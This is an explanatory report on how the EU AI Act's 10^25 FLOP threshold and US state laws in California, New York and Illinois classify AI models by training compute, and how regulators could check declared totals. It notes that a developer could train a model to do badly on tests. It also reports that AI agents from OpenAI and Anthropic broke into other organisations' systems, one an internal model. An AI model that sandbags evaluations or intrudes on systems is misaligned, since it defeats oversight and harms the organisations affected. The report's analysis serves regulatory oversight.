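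A model can also cross 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to report it. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The first company has not crossed the threshold, and the second would not ordinarily have a developer's duties because it added less than a third of the original compute. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the developer. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications were large enough to meet the test.

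### Two ways to count

The first method works from the model's design. For most large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these Erben and colleagues count only the active ones.

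The second method works from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so the developer has to use the figure for the format it trained in. For an H100, the 16-bit figure is 989 trillion FLOP/s, and using the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit training run would roughly double the total. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whether the operation uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

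Developers can use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and they record their assumptions. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates, with the geometric mean determining the tier. If Erben and colleagues had to choose, they would mainly use the hardware method, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design.

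The hardware method suits the Commission's definition less well. Chip logs record everything a cluster did, including work that the guidelines exclude, such as evaluations and training models to score answers, and they may not show which operation belonged to which activity. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advised against excluding particular techniques. The Commission's list of exceptions goes against that advice, and a developer that wants to use the exceptions needs more detailed records than a total of chip-hours. Chip logs also omit work done on other companies' machines, such as when a developer pays to generate synthetic data with a rival's model.

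### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to try both methods. It has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware method, Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours, or 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds, and utilisation of around 40 per cent:

(1.1 × 10^11) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

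The inputs are plausible. Meta used 16,384 H100s, according to Erben and colleagues, so 31 million chip-hours would take 79 days if every chip ran throughout. That is within the two to four months they give as the usual length of a leading training run. They also report a more detailed calculation from the model's design, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25, between the other two results.

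Utilisation is the least certain input. Language model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent, which would put the hardware estimate between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25. The European Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples, which gives 5.5 × 10^25. All of these figures are above the threshold.

### When the error matters

The two methods usually agree about as well as they do for Llama. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work in which the largest difference was about a factor of two.

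A twofold error can change a model's tier only if the model's true total lies between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For Llama to belong below the threshold, its total would have to be almost four times too high. Grok-3's total, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have to be 46 times too high. Errors therefore matter least for the largest models, which regulators most want to catch.

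The permitted error of 30 per cent can put an honest estimate on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used just over 10^25, and one that estimates 1.4 × 10^25 could have used slightly less than 10^25. If an estimate is between those figures, an outsider who finds that the actual compute was on the other side of the threshold has not shown that the developer did anything wrong. The European Commission tells developers whose estimates are below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, but does not ask them to notify it as a precaution.

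Epoch AI's survey gives numerical estimates for 25 models at or above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and nine of them are below 2 × 10^25. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its test scores, which is much less exact. In trials on models with known totals, the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold.

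### When developers have to notify

The two-week period starts when a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins. Erben and colleagues identify six moments at which a developer might be said to know this.

| Moment | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Approximate size of the model and the most compute available |
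| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Design, rough parameter count and amount of data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and a better compute estimate |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and training plan |
| Starting to train | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| Finishing | Typically 2–6 months later | The final total |

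They favour the fourth. By then the estimate is reliable, but the developer has not yet used most of the compute. The European Commission chose a similar point, telling developers to estimate the total before they start the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, they must notify without delay, and within two weeks at most. A company that commits its chips five days before training could notify on the ninth day of training and still meet the two-week limit.

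A notification should give the estimated total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer reached it. That is more than Biden's order specifically required. The second digit is more precise than a 30 per cent margin of error can justify, but it commits the developer to a number that the Commission can later compare with records.

A developer that notifies early has no finished model to test, so it has to rely on forecasts if it wants to dispute the presumption, and the Commission learns little about risk. A company that keeps updating one model indefinitely also has no single moment at which to notify. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a company should notify when it commits to a training programme that will exceed the threshold within a set time.

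### How many models cross the threshold, and should it move?

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the official text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

Epoch AI's survey, which stops in mid-2025, lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch could not confidently rule out. Epoch considers its estimates highly precise for only nine of the 33, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The number of models above the threshold is almost certainly much higher now. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.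 If that is roughly right, about as many models now exceed 10^26 FLOP as exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 in mid-2025.

Erben and colleagues made their own forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their uncertainty ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models. These ranges are too wide for a regulator to decide how many staff to hire, but the forecast shows how quickly a fixed threshold could become unmanageable.

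Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close scrutiny. In mid-2025 the higher threshold might have captured too few. Only two models in Epoch AI's survey have numerical estimates above 10^26, though eight others have no estimate. Epoch AI forecasts that the higher threshold would capture somewhat more than 20 models by the start of 2027. Any fixed threshold would soon need changing again, so Erben and colleagues propose a review twice a year. They also consider tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size, but warn that developers could then influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

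If the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of ability, it has to fall as algorithms improve, because models then need less compute to reach that level. Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on whether it wants to watch the leading models or every model that can do certain things. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours the first aim and so a higher threshold. But a model does not become less dangerous because a better one appears, unless society has built defences against it in the meantime.

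### Does compute still track ability?

The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models improve. Some developments weaken the link between compute and ability more than others.

As training methods become more efficient, the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today can therefore be more capable than one trained with well over that amount in 2023, which makes compute a less reliable way to compare models from different years. Compute is still linked to capability at any one time, because a developer with better methods can usually get a stronger model by using more compute. Erben and colleagues observe that companies have tended to use the compute they save to train larger models.

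Post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, is a more direct problem. It counts towards the total, but a small amount can greatly improve a particular skill. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. Small models improved in this way still seem to lack the broad reasoning of larger ones, so this is better evidence about narrow skills than about general ability. However, a narrow skill such as hacking may be enough to cause harm.

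Post-training has also become a larger share of training compute. By the same study's rough estimate, one of the main post-training stages added about 1 per cent to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20 per cent of its budget for the R1 model on post-training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. That breaks the pattern of ever-larger pre-training runs, but it matters less for the European rule because the cumulative total also includes later training.

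Compute used when a model answers does not count toward the total. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and often do better when they work for longer. Two customers can therefore get different levels of ability from the same model, with the same training total, by paying for different amounts of work. For this reason, Epoch AI would not infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page for November 2026 puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. The same operations do count if the developer keeps the answers private and trains on them before deployment.

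Distillation is the hardest case for the threshold, because the Commission deliberately leaves the parent model's training compute out of the student's total. The student inherits some of the results of that training, so its total can seriously understate the work behind its abilities. The exclusion is still reasonable as accounting. A developer using a rival's model often cannot know how much compute went into it, and counting that compute could bring hundreds of small students of one large parent into the tier, most of them much weaker than the parent.

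Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only a first filter. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, and Erben and colleagues say that the classification does not have to be perfect because the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. Lennart Heim co-wrote that study and, with Koessler, an earlier case for compute thresholds, so the two are not independent support. The reply is still convincing for models that the filter wrongly includes, since their developers have an incentive to dispute the presumption.

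The Act's oversight is weaker for capable models below the compute threshold. Their developers have no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to identify these models itself. That should be possible for a widely used model that outsiders can test, but is much less likely for one with few users. Designation may also come too late to govern training, because the developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. When a model crosses the threshold, its developer has those duties immediately, possibly in the middle of training.

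## How the EU checks what developers declare

Developers calculate their own compute totals, so the European threshold works only if the Commission can detect incorrect totals. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had legal powers to check them, which it uses through its AI Office, the supervisor of general-purpose models. The developers' duties began a year earlier, but until August the office could engage with them only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information.

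### Powers under the AI Act

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer for its technical documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Erben and colleagues note that the documentation must cover training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use, even for models below the threshold. A developer that has never notified the Commission should therefore still have a compute figure on file. The Commission can't use Article 91 to request information from the company that rents chips to the developer, only from the developer itself.

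If the information the AI Office requests from a developer is not enough to assess compliance, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk tier. If a developer places its model below the threshold, the office must therefore find the requested information insufficient before it can evaluate the model.

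The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

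This access is meant for testing what a model can do, but it would help a little with checking compute. An inspector who has the parameters can count them to get one of the two numbers in the formula based on a model's design. The other number, the quantity of training data, cannot be worked out from the parameters, so the inspector would still need training logs.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement.

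The Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine developers for negligence as well as intent, and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is itself an infringement. A developer that understates its compute in reply to a request therefore risks a fine for that, in addition to any fine for failing to notify. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

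Articles 91 to 93 do not mention searching offices or taking sworn testimony. The US government had both powers under the Defense Production Act when it surveyed developers in 2024.

### Staff and reporting channels

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. Epoch AI's survey already listed 33 models above the threshold in mid-2025, so the unit has at best about one person per model. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

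The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels for reporting possible violations:

- The whistleblower tool is for people who work with the developers of AI models or systems.
- A separate channel is for companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model.
- The complaint tool is open to anyone, but it covers AI systems that the office supervises, meaning products such as chatbots, and not the models inside them.

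Read literally, none of the three suits an independent researcher who suspects a developer has understated a model's training compute. The researcher's best option may be to persuade the scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to request information from the developer.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. The date fits the earliest news coverage. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some outlets give later dates because they count from a public confirmation. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*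 (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, dates Virkkunen's confirmation to 29 August, while TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) refers to a press briefing on 1 September.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Separately, it asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, but left out others with which it was already in close contact. The number of companies that received requests is therefore not the number in the systemic-risk tier. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

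The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These all concern whether developers carry out the tier's duties. None of the reported questions was about training compute, although the letters are not public and may cover more. Mätzler's account suggests that the office expected developers to have already checked their own models against the criteria for systemic risk.

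The letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one, according to Euractiv. A false answer to the first request may therefore be riskier than no answer.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen described the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, in remarks quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Those match the August questions, so the October reports may describe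 the same letters. On 24 November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission as questioning the two companies, and no fine had become public.

### A worked case: is it really 0.8 × 10^25?

When the Commission asks for documentation, a developer might declare that a model's training took 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. The permitted error of 30 per cent would cover a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25. But the true total would be 1.2 × 10^25 if the developer had left out a third of the compute, and 8 × 10^25 if it had left out nine-tenths.

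At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kW of power, about half for the chip itself and half for the rest of the server, the network and cooling, the run uses about 10 GWh of electricity. The table applies the same assumptions to the three totals and adds the running time on 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

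| True total | H100-hours | Electricity | Time on 16,384 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 million | 8 GWh | 14 days |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.4 million | 12 GWh | 21 days |
| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 56 million | 79 GWh | 143 days |

Erben and colleagues describe a range of checks that a regulator could use. Here is how well seven of them would work in this case, and whether each could also reveal an undeclared run.

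| Check | Tells 0.8 from 1.2? | Tells 0.8 from 8? | Reveals undeclared runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | No | Yes, if the developer has not falsified both | No |
| Energy use | No | Yes, with metered data | No |
| Cloud providers' records | Only with measured utilisation | Usually | Yes, on the clouds covered |
| Identifying cloud customers | No | No | Provides leads |
| Register of clusters | No | Only for owners of small clusters | Provides leads |
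| Benchmark scores | No | Often | Only if the model is available to test |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Comparing the developer's own figures

The easiest check is to compare an estimate of training compute based on the model's design with one based on the hardware. If the developer used only one method, the Commission can request the inputs for the other under Article 91.

Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so if the design method gives 0.8 × 10^25 and the chip logs give 1.2 × 10^25, the gap is not evidence of a false declaration. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That limit is very generous, since a developer could declare 0.8 × 10^25 when its logs pointed to 8 × 10^25 and still not exceed it. Honest differences rarely seem to exceed a factor of two, so the Commission would do better to ask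 for an explanation well before the difference reaches ten. Erben and colleagues do suggest requesting a more detailed justification as a further step.

A developer can also defeat the comparison by falsifying both sets of inputs. If it reduces the reported training data and chip-hours by a third each, the two estimates still agree, but both are too low. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this check cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies all the information.

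### Energy use

The Commission can make a third estimate from a run's electricity use, dividing it by the power per chip to get chip-hours and then using the hardware method to get FLOP.

The weak point is utilisation, the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. Suppose the developer whose run took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP truthfully reports 12 GWh and 8.4 million chip-hours. It can still arrive at 0.8 × 10^25 by claiming 27 per cent utilisation when the real figure was 40. The claim is believable because 27 per cent is within the usual range. To explain 79 GWh in the same way, a developer would have to claim 4 per cent, and a company is unlikely to run an expensive cluster that badly for months.

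The energy figure is a useful check only if it comes from a meter. But the Act accepts an estimate, and a developer may produce one by multiplying its chip-hours by a standard power rating. The energy figure is then the hardware estimate in different units, so the two will agree even if the chip-hours are false. The electricity bill comes from an outside company, which makes it harder to fake, but it usually covers a whole data centre. Erben and colleagues note that the data would have to be detailed enough to isolate the training run.

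### Cloud providers' records

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep records for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues would use these records to determine what kind of work a customer did and how much.

A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks has probably trained a large model. Fixed rules or a machine-learning classifier, applied to more detailed activity data, could distinguish training from other work more accurately. The regulator can estimate the amount of compute by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or by using data on traffic between the chips. Both methods give only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

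In the worked case, an invoice for 8.4 million chip-hours would contradict a developer's report of 5.6 million. The developer could reply that the other 2.8 million were used for evaluations and experiments, which the Commission's guidelines exclude from the total. It could also admit to all 8.4 million and claim low utilisation. The provider would need measurements of utilisation and of the kind of work the chips did to rule out these explanations. An invoice for 56 million chip-hours would be much harder to explain, unless the developer had enough customers of its own to account for the difference.

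A developer could also split the run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP equally between two cloud providers. Each would see only 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP and have no reason to think that the run had crossed the threshold. The regulator would have to combine both providers' records to find the total.

### Looking for undeclared runs

If a developer has declared nothing, the authority has no figure to compare, so it has to start with the companies that could have trained a large model.

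One approach is a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers, like the one in President Biden's order but covering every large customer. Erben and colleagues compare such a rule to the EU's rules against money laundering. The checks could cover a customer's corporate structure, its ultimate owners and its reasons for needing the chips. This could expose a shell company that rents chips for a known developer, but a list of customers would not show whether any of them had used 0.8 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

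The authority could also keep a register of large clusters and their owners. To build it, the authority could use public announcements, require owners to report, or require chip vendors to disclose large sales. Satellite images, energy tracking and other intelligence could reveal unreported clusters. Erben and colleagues would reserve these intrusive methods as a last resort for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

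A register is most useful for showing that a company could not have completed a training run of a given size. A company with 2,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, so it could not have completed a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time without renting more chips. A register would add almost nothing for the largest companies, because officials could already guess that they have enough chips to cross the threshold. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which together could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours and one of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in about a week.

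### Working backwards from test scores

The regulator can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does, without seeing confidential information. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold.

Estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are too imprecise to settle close cases. Epoch AI's were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, while 0.8 and 1.2 times the threshold differ by a factor of only 1.5. A tenfold gap is usually large enough to notice, but distillation or better training methods can also raise a model's score far above what its training compute would suggest. A surprising score can therefore justify a request for documents, but it is weak evidence for imposing a fine.

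Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. A developer could train its model to do badly on the relevant tests, or submit a weaker version than the one it sells. The regulator would then see a low score that seemed to confirm the declared total and would have no reason to look further.

### Whistleblowers

An employee with access to the training logs could determine in an afternoon whether the true figure was 0.8 or 1.2, which none of the other checks can reliably do. Employees of cloud providers could also help, since they may see a developer's activity without working for it.

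Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations. Erben and colleagues leave open whether the directive is enough or the AI Office needs further measures. Its protection is probably weakest for the engineers who know these totals, because many of them work in the United States, and an EU directive is of limited use to someone who lives in California and works for a company there. California law protects some disclosures, but an employee would have to be confident that it covered a report to a European regulator.

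Even a willing employee may not know how much compute went into training a model. A developer can split the work among several teams, with one generating synthetic data, another running the pre-training and a third handling reinforcement learning. Each team could know its own share without knowing that the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that record their own activity for inspectors, which would reduce the need for human sources but are not yet available.

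### Evidence outside the EU

The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to research that Erben and colleagues cite, and so are most chip vendors. To obtain records directly from a US cloud provider, the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or get cooperation from the US government, which dropped its own compute reporting in 2025.

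Article 91 offers a partial workaround. The Commission can ask a developer for any information it needs to assess compliance, which should include invoices and usage reports from the developer's cloud provider. A developer that wanted to hide a run would then have to forge another company's documents, which is riskier than adjusting its own estimate. Erben and colleagues propose a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for data to prove they have complied.

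Neither version works well when the developer owns the cloud. Google, for example, develops models and runs data centres, so no independent company invoices it for the chips it uses. The Commission could still look for contradictions in Google's internal records, and a large company would find it hard to falsify all of them, but every record would come from Google.

### Models used only in-house

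A developer can break the reporting rules only if the Act covers its model, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that a developer never releases. This question became urgent when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

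The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models rests on its definitions. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. 虎嗅网 adds that the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. If so, the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only with release, and the rules do not cover a model that escapes during internal testing.

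Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they use only internally. The preamble to the Act makes an exception for some of these models, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission also treats different stages of a model's development as the same model, so an internal version of a model that later goes on sale is arguably covered. The notification rule supports this reading, because the duty to notify can arise months before release.

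These arguments are convincing for models on their way to market, but weaker for a research model that the developer never intends to sell. If such a model does not meet the definition of a general-purpose model, it cannot be one with systemic risk, so the preamble's stricter treatment of systemic-risk models does not apply. Supporters of coverage could reply that a model which writes a company's software every day is in ordinary use and no longer a research project. That reading would cover many of the most important in-house models, but not those that exist only for experiments.

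The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have not resolved the dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contested the Act's reach as soon as the requests became public. If the Commission fined a company over an in-house model, the company could challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice, which would have to interpret the definitions.

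In-house models are also the hardest to check. Outsiders cannot test them, and no other companies build on them and could complain. That leaves records of chip use, a register of clusters and the developer's own employees as sources of evidence. If the narrow reading of the Act is correct, a developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, use it only for internal research, and truthfully tell the Commission that it had nothing to declare.

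## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: published frameworks and outside audits

In Europe, a developer whose model crosses the threshold has to give the Commission a compute figure. California, New York and Illinois also sort developers by training compute, but California's law does not require them to report their totals, and the other two laws follow it closely. The states rely more on requiring large developers to publish, and then follow, a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

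### How the three laws compare

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. A group of experts he convened then published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, builds on that report.

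New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

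The California column below comes from the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The New York column is based on summaries by IRMI, an insurance publisher, and the New York Law Journal (2025). The Illinois column is based on Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The comparison of audits and whistleblower rules comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

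| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
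| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
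| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must also describe the capability thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Each company therefore writes its own capability thresholds, although the state sets the compute threshold. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

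Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties under SB 53. They must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report an incident.

### How would a state know that a developer has crossed 10^26?

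Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. It does not have to notify the state at that point. The seven items required in the report that accompanies each new model include its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. In Illinois, large developers will file a disclosure statement with their main contacts and places of business, according to local radio station Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

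In practice, a state learns that a company is in the tier when the company publishes a framework or files a report. If a company does neither, officials cannot tell whether it is below the threshold, has miscounted, or is hiding a training run. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect records or demand a compute total. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under other laws, but needs a reason to investigate.

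Outside estimates could supply that reason, although those based on test scores are too rough for models near the threshold. European notifications would be more exact, because any model above 10^26 also exceeds the EU threshold and its developer has to tell the Commission the model's total training compute. But SB 53 gives California no right to see that total. A published list of European systemic-risk models would not show which ones exceed 10^26, because the EU threshold is lower.

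An employee could report a hidden training run, but SB 53's strongest protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster may not qualify and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The new protections apply to disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to disclosures to the European AI Office.

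Even an honest developer may be unsure how much compute to count. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but it does not mention synthetic data. The European guidelines usually count the compute used to generate such data if the data is private. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate private training data. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 under the European guidelines, but only 8 × 10^25 on a narrow reading of SB 53, which is too low to put the developer in the tier.

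Modified models can also escape coverage. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the resulting model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. Yet neither company appears to be a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the compute that each company itself used or intended to use.

The Legislature anticipated some of these difficulties. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, whether a company can tell before training starts if it will be covered, and how simple the test is. These aims conflict because a developer can forecast its compute before training, but outsiders struggle to confirm the figure. Outsiders can confirm revenue more easily, but a company's past revenue is a poor guide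 to the models it will train next.

As in Europe, this matters little for the largest developers because they are far above the threshold. The uncertain cases are companies that have enough revenue to count as large and whose biggest model used close to 10^26 operations. A small change in their compute total decides whether all of the law's duties apply to them or none do.

### The first year of SB 53

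The largest developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as the Legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings. That they have frameworks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law made companies more open. Under SB 53, a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about following it.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first annual report, which will contain anonymised and combined information about incidents, is not due until 2027. During 2026, outsiders could not use official records to find out how many incidents companies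 had reported or which companies had reported none.

Many serious events may not need a report at all. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
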